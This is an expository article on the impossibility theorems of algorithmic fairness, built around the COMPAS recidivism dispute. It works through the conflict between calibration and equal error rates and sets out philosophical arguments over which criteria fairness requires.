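# Impossibility theorems of algorithmic fairness: calibration versus equal error rates

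## The COMPAS dispute and the measures of fairness

When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect risk score cannot both indicate the same probability of that outcome in each group and give people with the same outcome the same average score regardless of group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), independently proved versions of this result after a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict who will reoffend.

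The dispute began on May 23, 2016, when the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which charged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail. The software uses their answers and criminal records to calculate several risk scores, which express how likely a person is to commit a new offence, commit a new violent offence or miss a court date. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not among the questions. ProPublica wrote that the scores were based on 137 questions. The company disputed this in 2018 in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most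 of the 137 items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. The exact formula is a trade secret.

Judges act on the scores. In Wisconsin, COMPAS rated Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, as a high risk for violence. After seeing the score, Judge James Babler rejected a plea deal in which the prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison. On appeal, Babler reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

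### How ProPublica tested the scores

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters built their dataset. They filed a public records request and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored by the Broward County Sheriff's Office in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release while awaiting trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to court records through April 1, 2016. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% were matched incorrectly.

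ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, a period it took from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. To compare errors, the reporters set out to drop everyone with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people, 3,696 of them Black and 2,454 white. According to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores interest supervision agencies more than low ones do, so ProPublica set the threshold, the score above which a person counts as high risk, at 4. "High risk" below means a score of 5 or higher. A positive is a person with a new arrest within two years, and a negative is a person without one.

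| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low risk (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, high risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low risk (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, high risk (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |

These eight counts are enough to work out the base rates, the error rates and the predictive values for this score at this threshold.

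The base rate is the share of a group that is positive. It is 51% among Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% among white defendants (966 of 2,454).

ProPublica based its case on error rates. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives classed as high risk, which was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of actual positives classed as low risk, which was 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966). So Black defendants with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be classed as high risk, while white defendants with a new arrest were more often classed as low risk. A tool has equal error rates when both rates are the same in each group. Computer scientists also call this equalized odds or error rate balance. COMPAS fails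 this test by a wide margin, as does its separate score for violent offences, which has false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use a related condition that needs no threshold. A score has balance for the negative class if actual negatives receive the same average score in each group, and balance for the positive class if the same holds for actual positives. If the only possible scores are 0 for low risk and 1 for high risk, the average score of the negatives is the false positive rate, and balance for both classes is equivalent to equal error rates.

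### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page paper that relied on a different ratio from the same counts, the positive predictive value. This is the share of people classed as high risk who turn out to be positive. Of 2,174 high-risk Black defendants, 1,369 (63%) had a new arrest, as did 505 of 854 high-risk white defendants (59%). Predictive parity, which requires this value to be the same in each group, therefore nearly holds. ProPublica had itself published these percentages as evidence that COMPAS was about equally accurate for both groups. Northpointe dismissed the error rates as of no practical use to someone working in a criminal justice agency. That view is understandable, because a judge who reads a score does not yet know which defendants will turn out to be negative.

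Both complaints about false alarms concern the same people, defendants labeled high-risk who did not reoffend, but the rates are calculated from different totals. The 805 Black false positives are 45% of all Black defendants who did not reoffend, much higher than the 23% for white defendants. They are also 37% of all Black defendants labeled high-risk, slightly lower than the 41% for white defendants.

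Northpointe complained, with some basis, that ProPublica had presented one kind of error as if it were the other. The original article's table has a row labeled "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" that gives 44.9% and 23.5%, and a reader could easily take these for shares of everyone with the label. In its July 2016 response, ProPublica made this mistake outright by describing 45% of the higher-risk Black defendants as misclassified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also defines the false positive rate with the wrong denominator. The confusion doesn't affect ProPublica's counts, but it is a reason to check the denominator of any percentage in this literature.

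### The test for calibration

A separate defence came from three researchers in criminal justice. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, said that they held no brief for COMPAS, or for risk scores at sentencing, but that ProPublica had ignored the accepted way to test for bias. In educational and psychological testing, a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. They applied this standard to 5,278 of ProPublica's defendants, using regressions to predict a new arrest from the COMPAS score, age and gender. Adding race to the model made no significant difference, and the relationship between score and arrest had the same slope for both groups. By risk level, the rates of new arrest were:

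| COMPAS level | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The fit is close at the upper risk levels and looser at the lower ones. Where it is off, Black defendants were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label, which is the opposite of the bias ProPublica alleged.

Calibration in its full form, called calibration within groups, requires that in each group, a fraction *x* of the people given a score of *x* are positive. COMPAS scores do not meet this requirement as they stand, because a 7 out of 10 is a rank and does not mean a 70% chance. Flores and colleagues tested a weaker property, which Chouldechova defines as calibration: people with the same score should be equally likely to be positive whichever group they belong to. If the groups match at every score, replacing each score with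 the rate of new arrests observed at that score makes the scores calibrated within groups.

Calibration applies to each score separately, whereas predictive parity pools everyone above a threshold, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both "predictive parity". For example, a score might have two possible values above the threshold, 50% and 80%, each exactly right in both groups. In group A, 80 of the 100 people above the threshold have the 50% score and 20 have the 80% score, so 40 + 16 = 56 of them are positive. Group B has the opposite mix, 20 and 80, so 10 + 64 = 74 are positive. The score is calibrated, but the positive predictive values are 56% and 74%. Calibration guarantees predictive parity only when the score has just two values, low and high, as Chouldechova notes.

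A mild form of this effect is probably behind the gap between 63% and 59% in Broward County. Within each of the medium and high levels, the groups differ by two or three points, but Black defendants make up a larger share of the high level than of the medium level, which raises their pooled figure.

### The quarrel over method

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on the wrong population, since Northpointe built them for people on probation and parole, not pretrial defendants. But Broward County used the scales on pretrial defendants, so the objection applies at least as much to the county as to ProPublica. They further objected that ProPublica had collapsed three risk levels into two. ProPublica had already tried counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, and found false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants,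 a larger ratio than with its original cutoff. Chouldechova likewise found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds, and showed that some imbalance must appear whenever predictive parity holds and base rates differ.

ProPublica's regression is harder to defend. The reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after controlling for age, gender, prior crimes and later recidivism. Flores and colleagues objected that this explains a score by an event that comes after it. A group with more new arrests would also be expected to have a higher average score. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* said the regression looked for a link between race and score that other factors could not explain, and cited it as proof that the reporters had not neglected base rates.

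ProPublica also offered likelihood ratios as proof. The likelihood ratio here is the share of rearrested defendants who were classed as high risk divided by the share of other defendants who were. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. The eight counts contradict this, since 59% of white defendants classed as high risk were rearrested, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a high-risk label should raise the odds of a new arrest. Those odds began at about 0.65 to 1 for white defendants and 1.06 to 1 for Black defendants, and the larger increase for white defendants does not make up the difference.

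### Two ideas of treating people alike

The competing measures of fairness rest on different intuitions. Those who favour calibration or predictive parity think a score should mean the same thing for every defendant. If a 7 signals one level of danger in a Black defendant and another in a white one, a judge who treats all 7s alike is treating unlike cases as like. Those who favour equal error rates think that two people who will never be arrested again should be equally likely to be labelled high-risk, whatever their race. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment supports both views, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so it cannot decide between them. The statistician Andrew Gelman made much the same point to ProPublica, saying that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

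A third measure, statistical parity, requires only that the same share of each group be classed as high risk. The shares here are 59% and 35%. Neither side relied on this measure, and Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

### What the data record

All of these figures count arrests, so the table records an offender who is never caught as a negative and a person arrested for something they did not do as a positive. If police are more likely to arrest offenders of one race, this distorts the base rates and changes every measure. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues point out in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) that a tool may look fair as a predictor of arrest but be unfair, by the same measure, as a predictor of offending. They cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which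 police actively look for. ProPublica counted misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, so part of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect policing, but the data are not enough to determine how much.

One remedy is to count only violent arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the tradeoff designers face, since data on violent arrests are more meaningful but scarcer. These data are also biased, and the bias can run in either direction depending on the crime and the place. Fogliato and colleagues examined violent incidents with one victim and one offender that police in 16 states, not including Florida, reported between 2007 and 2016. Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders once they controlled for the state. For assault and robbery, the rates were generally higher for white offenders, largely because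 police made fewer arrests in places where more of the offenders were Black.

ProPublica also made an error in building its dataset, which Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, identified by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. People screened after April 1, 2014 could not have two full years of records by April 2016. ProPublica correctly dropped those who had no new arrest but kept those who did. This wrongly included 998 people counted as reoffending and raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. By 2019, researchers had been using the dataset for three years, and Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had also missed the error.

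The correction does not change false positive rates, since they involve only negatives. False negative rates hardly change (28% for Black defendants as before, 49% instead of 48% for white defendants), because the surplus positives had much the same scores as the other positives. Positive predictive values drop to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. ProPublica's central finding therefore stands, while Northpointe's predictive parity becomes slightly less exact, with a gap of six points instead of four. The base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the gap between them stays about the same.

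## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Most of the gap between the false positive rates of Black and white defendants comes from the gap between their base rates. Chouldechova explained why with a formula that links the quantities in the dispute:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate, PPV is its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates. In the formula, p/(1 − p) is positives divided by negatives, (1 − PPV)/PPV is false positives divided by true positives, and 1 − FNR is true positives divided by positives. The formula holds because the positives and true positives cancel when these ratios are multiplied, leaving false positives divided by negatives, which is the FPR. For Black defendants, this gives 1,901/1,795 × 805/1,369 × 1,369/1,901 = 805/1,795, or 45%.

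If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates differ only through p/(1 − p), so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose white defendants had the Black group's positive predictive value (63%) and false negative rate (28%) but kept their own base rate. Their false positive rate would be 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. If Black defendants instead had the white group's values and kept their own base rate, the false positive rates would be 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for 15 to 17 points of the actual 21-point gap. The arithmetic is the same whether the base rates reflect offending or policing.

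Designers do not control the base rates, but they can choose which of the other quantities to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated that if Black defendants had the same positive predictive value and false positive rate as white defendants, their false negative rate would rise from 28% to around 70%. She suggested that equalizing both error rates and letting the predictive values differ may be better, at least in some cases. If both error rates were 35% in both groups, close to COMPAS's performance on the two groups combined, 66% of high-risk Black defendants and 55% of high-risk white defendants would be rearrested.

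A classifier with no false positives is an exception that people often miss. Its false positive rate is zero and its positive predictive value is 100% in every group, whatever the base rates, and it can also have the same false negative rate in each group. Suppose group A has 50 positives among 100 people, group B has 30 among 100, and the classifier labels only 25 and 15 of these positives as high risk. All three rates are then equal across the groups, although the classifier misses half of the positives. (A classifier whose high-risk label is always wrong can also equalize them.) But the low-risk label still means different things in the two groups, since 25 of the 75 people with that label in group A are positive (33%), compared with 15 of 85 in group B (18%). Calibration requires these shares to be equal too.

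### The theorem for risk scores

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that a threshold can break predictive parity even when each score is the person's true probability. A score with many values therefore needs its own theorem.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can have calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class all at once in only two cases. The first is when everyone's outcome can be determined from the data, so a score of 0 for negatives and 1 for positives meets all three conditions. The second is when the groups have equal base rates, so giving everyone the base rate as their score also meets them, though this score doesn't distinguish between people.

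The proof starts with calibration. If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.7, their scores add up to 70, and calibration means that 70 of them are positive. The same holds at every other score, so the group's scores add up to its number of positives. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that the average score equals the base rate, p.

Now let x be the average score of the group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. Negatives make up a fraction 1 − p of the group and positives a fraction p, so

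(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to y = 1 − ((1 − p)/p)x.

This is a straight line, and its slope depends only on the base rate. For a group with a base rate of 0.5 the line is y = 1 − x, and for a group with a base rate of 0.3 it is y = 1 − 2.33x. Some points on the two lines are:

| Average score of negatives (x) | Average score of positives (y), base rate 0.5 | Average score of positives (y), base rate 0.3 |
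|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. If the base rates differ, the lines meet only at x = 0, y = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every negative must then have a score of 0 and every positive a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same and the conflict disappears.

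The proof applies however the scores were produced, whether by a judge or a formula, and whether or not they use group membership. Kleinberg and his coauthors give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's probability of being a carrier must give skewed probabilities for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex a higher average risk than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other.

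Calibration also conflicts with statistical parity when base rates differ, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, while statistical parity requires the same average in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends such results to every finite checklist of fairness criteria. It also proves that when base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the data, both overall and within each outcome class, removes everything that helps to predict the outcome.

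When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions at once. But Kleinberg and colleagues note that a score that gives each person the best available estimate may still fail the balance conditions, and in that case any score that meets them is less accurate.

### Ways around the theorem

One way to escape the conflict is to drop one of the balance conditions. In the example above, positives can average 0.8 in both groups if negatives average 0.2 in one group and 0.09 in the other. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that calibration is compatible with only one such constraint on errors, such as equal false negative rates. They also found that any algorithm that satisfies both calibration and that constraint is no better than randomizing a percentage of an existing classifier's predictions. This remedy is unattractive because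 it makes predictions worse for some people without improving them for anyone else.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the labels. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives an example with two groups of 50 people. Group 1 has 40 positives and group 2 has 10. A classifier labels all the positives as high risk, along with 2 of the 10 negatives in group 1 and 8 of the 40 in group 2, so both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of zero. If each high-risk person's score is the share of high-risk people in their group who are positive, 95% in group 1 and 56% in group 2, and everyone else's score is 0, then the score is calibrated within groups and a single threshold of 50% produces equal error rates. Balance still fails, as it must, because the average score of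 positives is 95% in group 1 and 56% in group 2.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at a given threshold. This requires a classifier that has equal error rates and meets a further condition in each group: the share of positives must be at or above the threshold among people it labels high-risk and below the threshold among people it labels low-risk. More informative data make such a classifier easier to find. By adjusting the COMPAS scores, they eliminated the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Their method has to change some scores at random, and it equalizes error rates only at a threshold, or a range of thresholds, chosen in advance. The predictive values remain unequal, as Chouldechova's formula implies.

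### How large the conflict is

The theorem establishes that some unfairness must remain but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for the amount. They assume only that the score is globally calibrated, which means that among all people with a score of z, counting both groups together, a fraction z are positive. Then

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × D.

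Miscalibration is the difference between the groups in the share of people at each score who are positive. Imbalance is the difference between the groups in average score, calculated separately for positives and negatives. The weight on each difference is the share of the population it concerns, multiplied by g(1 − g), where g is the first group's share of those people, so differences count most where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and their outcome (0 or 1). D is the first group's share of all positives minus its share of all negatives, which is zero when the base rates are equal.

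The proof splits up the covariance between group and outcome, which measures how strongly the two go together and equals vD, where v is the variance of the outcome. Sorting people by score splits this covariance into the weighted miscalibration and the covariance between group and score. Sorting people by outcome then splits the covariance between group and score into the weighted imbalance and vD(y − x), where y and x are now the average scores of all positives and all negatives. The weighted miscalibration and weighted imbalance therefore add up to vD(1 − (y − x)). For a globally calibrated score, v(1 − (y − x)) is the mean squared error. The theorem of Kleinberg and his coauthors is the special case in which every difference is zero, so either the error or D must be zero.

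Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for classifiers, which makes it possible to work out the total for COMPAS from ProPublica's eight counts. Each label is treated as a score equal to the overall rate of new arrests among people who have it, 61.9% for high risk and 31.8% for low risk. The mean squared error is (3,028 × 0.619 × 0.381 + 3,122 × 0.318 × 0.682) / 6,150 = 0.226. Black defendants are 66.3% of those with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one, so D is 0.116. The product is 0.0263, which divides up as follows:

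| Difference between Black and white defendants | Size | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests among high-risk people | 0.0384 | 0.0997 | 0.0038 |
| New arrests among low-risk people | 0.0614 | 0.1268 | 0.0078 |
| True positive rate (1 − FNR) | 0.1974 | 0.0313 | 0.0062 |
| False positive rate | 0.2139 | 0.0398 | 0.0085 |

The weights on the last two rows include a factor of 0.301, the difference between 61.9% and 31.8%. Differences in what the labels mean contribute 0.0116, and differences in error rates contribute 0.0147. Predictive parity concerns only high-risk defendants, but the groups' rearrest rates differ more among low-risk defendants. If COMPAS had equal error rates and the same mean squared error, differences in what the labels mean would have to contribute 0.0263.

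For a given population, the only other way to shrink the total is to predict better. Giving every defendant the overall rate of 47% would produce a mean squared error of 0.249. COMPAS's two labels reduce that error, and with it the total, by only 9%.

Elzayn and Goldin tested their equation on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, which covered income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model with increasing numbers of features, and the measured total closely matched the predicted one, falling as accuracy improved. This match supports their estimates but hardly tests the equation, which follows from algebra. Their tests of existing fairness methods are more informative. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased the total. When they penalized a COMPAS model only for imbalance among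 positives, the imbalance among negatives grew in the opposite direction.

The total is a limited measure of fairness because differences in opposite directions cancel out, so it can be small even when the individual differences are large. In the COMPAS table, all four differences are in the same direction, so none cancel out.

### How much a small tolerance helps

Few people would insist on exact equality. Kleinberg and his coauthors therefore proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score meets each of the three conditions to within a factor of 1 ± ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

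f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105. The base rates in Broward County are 12 percentage points apart, so a score that met all three conditions within this tolerance would have to give positives an average of at least 0.895, far higher than COMPAS can achieve. But f(ε) grows quickly with the tolerance. Above about 1.2%, it exceeds the 12-point gap, so the theorem no longer rules anything out for Broward County.

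Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) explored these larger tolerances in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that two groups could have while staying close on all three. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, many combinations were feasible for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20. More combinations were feasible when base rates were near 50% or positive predictive value was high.

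They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets covering school exams in Ukraine, student performance in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census data. For each outcome and each attribute, such as sex or race, they checked whether they could select some number of people so that all three quantities were nearly equal across groups. This was impossible in only 3 of 32 cases. One of these was a German exam for which the base rates were 27% among rural students and 9% among urban ones. However, they used the actual outcomes to pick people, so a model that has to predict the outcomes may be unable to find a suitable selection even where one exists.

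A real tool that meets the tolerance may still give disappointing results. Suppose Broward County had ignored a random 45% of the high-risk labels given to Black defendants and 15% of those given to white defendants. For Black and white defendants respectively, the positive predictive values would stay at about 63% and 59%, the false positive rates would fall to 25% and 20%, and the false negative rates would rise to 60% and 56%. All three gaps would be under 5 points. But the tool would miss more than half of the people who were later rearrested, and 46% of Black defendants labeled low-risk would be rearrested, compared with 31% of white defendants with the same label. Most of the unfairness would have moved to the low-risk label, which Bell and colleagues' three measures leave out.

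### Outcomes with more than two values

The conflict is less strict when the outcome is a quantity, such as income, instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person's score is the average outcome in their half of the range, 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half. Group 1 makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

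The average outcome is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in the other, and the score is far from perfect. Yet it is calibrated, because people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. It is also balanced, because people with the same outcome are in the same half and so have the same score. The example works because the groups differ only in which half people fall into, and the score predicts the half perfectly.

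Such exceptions will be rare among real scores. Elzayn and Goldin proved that the impossibility holds when two conditions are both met. First, group 1's share of the people with a given outcome either never falls or never rises as the outcome increases. Second, the average score of people with a given outcome changes no faster than the outcome itself. Their example breaks the second condition because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome passes 0.5.

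## Whether fairness requires calibration

The theorems create a dilemma only if fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that fairness requires at most calibration. He considered eleven proposed criteria, including calibration within groups, the two balance conditions, equal false positive and false negative rates, predictive parity and statistical parity. He asked which of them a predictor must meet to avoid being unfair to anyone because of their group. Whether people use the predictions fairly is a separate question, since they can make an unfair decision based on a fair prediction.

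The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. A predictor that scores people by reading the true odds off a coin they hold is perfectly fair.
3. Such a predictor can violate ten of the eleven criteria at once, even when base rates are equal.
4. So none of those ten criteria is necessary for fairness. Only calibration within groups survives.

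### People, coins and rooms

In the example, each person is randomly given a weighted coin and then randomly sent to room A or room B. A label on each coin gives its true chance of landing heads. A positive is a person whose coin lands heads. The predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score and classifies them as positive if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor can be expected to do as well.

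Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, room A has 9 + 1 = 10 positives among its 20 people, and room B has 6 + 4 = 10. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, yet the other figures all differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
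|---|---|---|
| Average score of positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share classed as positive | 60% | 50% |
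| Number classed as positive ÷ number positive | 1.2 | 1 |

For example, the positives in room A have an average score of (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125)/10, or 0.69. Each row violates one criterion. Calibration holds, because 9 of the 12 people with a score of 0.75 are positive, and the other scores also match their observed rates. The predictor fails the balance conditions even though the base rates are equal, because room A's coins are easier to predict.

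Hedden considers the objection that unequal error rates might count against a predictor without making it unfair overall. He answers that if the coin predictor is perfectly fair, they do not count against it at all. Another objection is that a prediction nobody acts on cannot be unfair. But anyone who makes this objection accepts that the predictor is fair, and even if the predictions carried prizes or penalties, nobody would be worse off because of their room.

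### Whether the example carries over to people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the argument for coins but deny that it covers most real predictions. One can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but nobody can release a defendant many times to estimate their chance of rearrest, so tools like COMPAS rely on the records of other defendants. Hertweck (2023) says in a summary of the same title that the group disputes the argument's relevance to machine learning, not its correctness.

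Viganò and colleagues think the source of the data matters morally. An insurer could set a driver's premium from that driver's own accidents, or from the accidents of people of the same age. The second method makes a careful driver pay for what others did. This conflicts with the principle, defended by several philosophers, that people should be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose that using other people's data raises the chance of preventing a serious wrong from 60% to 80%. They suggest that this benefit might make the prediction fair only if the harm of misclassification is also proportionate across groups, and that equal error rates might make it proportionate.

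This shows that equal error rates could still be necessary for predictions based on other people's data, which is all they claim. But the use of such data is a weak reason to require equal error rates. If it wrongs people to judge them by others' records, it wrongs everyone the tool scores, including those in the group with fewer errors. Hedden also gives a second version of the example, which replaces the coins with any behaviour, such as reoffending, and in which each person's score equals their probability of that behaviour. If these people go to the two rooms at random, error rates may again differ without anyone being treated unfairly because of their room.

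The second version still assumes that the scores are the true probabilities. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, are sympathetic to the objection that this makes the example fundamentally different from real prediction, since nobody knows a defendant's objective chance of reoffending, if there is such a thing.

Races also differ from rooms, as Hedden grants, because race is partly a social construction, has been a basis for oppression, and influences both how people behave and the facts that go into a prediction. He answers that one case of a fair predictor violating a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. This is logically correct, but it does not rule out the narrower claim that equal error rates are necessary between groups with a history of injustice. Anyone who makes this claim has to explain why the history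 should be corrected in the error rates rather than in the decisions or in society at large, where Hedden would often prefer to intervene.

Hedden also allows that violations of the ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness, for instance that a predictor relies on group membership. The example suggests why. The argument requires only that the arrangement be possible, but if the 40 people were split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of exactly this arrangement would be about one in 138 billion. Random assignment would make large groups nearly identical, so it is unlikely to explain a large gap in error rates between them.

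He also does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness. A predictor could use the labels in room A but give everyone in room B a score of 0.5. It would be calibrated within both rooms, since half the people in room B are positive, but it would ignore the evidence about each person in room B.

### What a score means

Hedden offers a separate argument that calibration is necessary, since surviving one counterexample does not prove that it is. He argues that a score should be equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Otherwise, anyone relying on the score would have to interpret it differently for each group, which seems to be treating people differently because of their group. He adds that this argument may support only the weaker form of calibration, which compares the groups at each score, because the further requirement that the score equal the actual rate concerns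 accuracy.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, eight equally large groups of people all have a risk score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% chance of the outcome. The actual rates are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

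The average is 80% for Black people, for white people and for each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is also calibrated for each combination of the two. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Given her score, her chance is 80% based on her race or age, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on all three. Calibration by race does not settle which figure applies to her. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and it is unclear which rate gives that person's own probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

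Calibrating the score for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group. A group can be a single person, whose base rate is either 0 or 1, so the only calibrated score is the correct outcome. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration to interpret the score. The problem is easy to miss in examples like Hedden's, where people have no characteristics except a coin and a room.

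This defeats the claim that calibration by race makes a score mean the same thing for any two individuals, but it does not defeat a more modest argument for calibration. Pleiss and his coauthors worried that if scores were miscalibrated by race, judges would have a reason to consider race when reading them. Calibration by race removes that reason, at least for a judge who knows only the score and the person's race. Which groups to calibrate for depends on which characteristics we most want judges to disregard, which is a moral question as much as a statistical one. Hu leaves open that calibration might be justified in some other way, but finds it "cold comfort" for a person to learn that members of their group are scored accurately on average.

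### The comparison with hiring

Calibration can also require scoring people by their group membership, which many people consider unfair. Hedden describes a case where the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A is known to have a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B a coin with a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B, so a person's score depends entirely on their room. If fairness cannot require both calibration and ignoring group membership, Hedden is inclined to give up the second requirement.

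In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we make the opposite choice in hiring. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

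| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified applicants judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who are | 84% | 27% |

Both error rates are 10% for men and for women, but the committee's verdicts are far from calibrated. Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under men's and women's names. They would find no bias here, because changing an applicant's sex would never change the result. To make the verdicts calibrated, the committee would have to favour men. Even if it gave every man a few extra points, men judged qualified might still be more likely to be qualified than women judged qualified, and it would be strange for men to call that bias against them.

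Lippert-Rasmussen therefore sees three claims that cannot all be true: miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, it is unfair in sentencing, and the two settings do not differ in this respect. He finds no relevant difference between them. Replacing the hiring committee with a computer that reached the same verdict on every applicant would give nobody a new complaint. It also does not seem to matter that prison is a harm and a job a benefit, or that courts belong to the state, since we would judge the hiring case the same way if the job were bad or the employer public. He concludes that miscalibration in sentencing is not unfair when it results from different base rates. If base rates were equal, it could still be a sign of bias.

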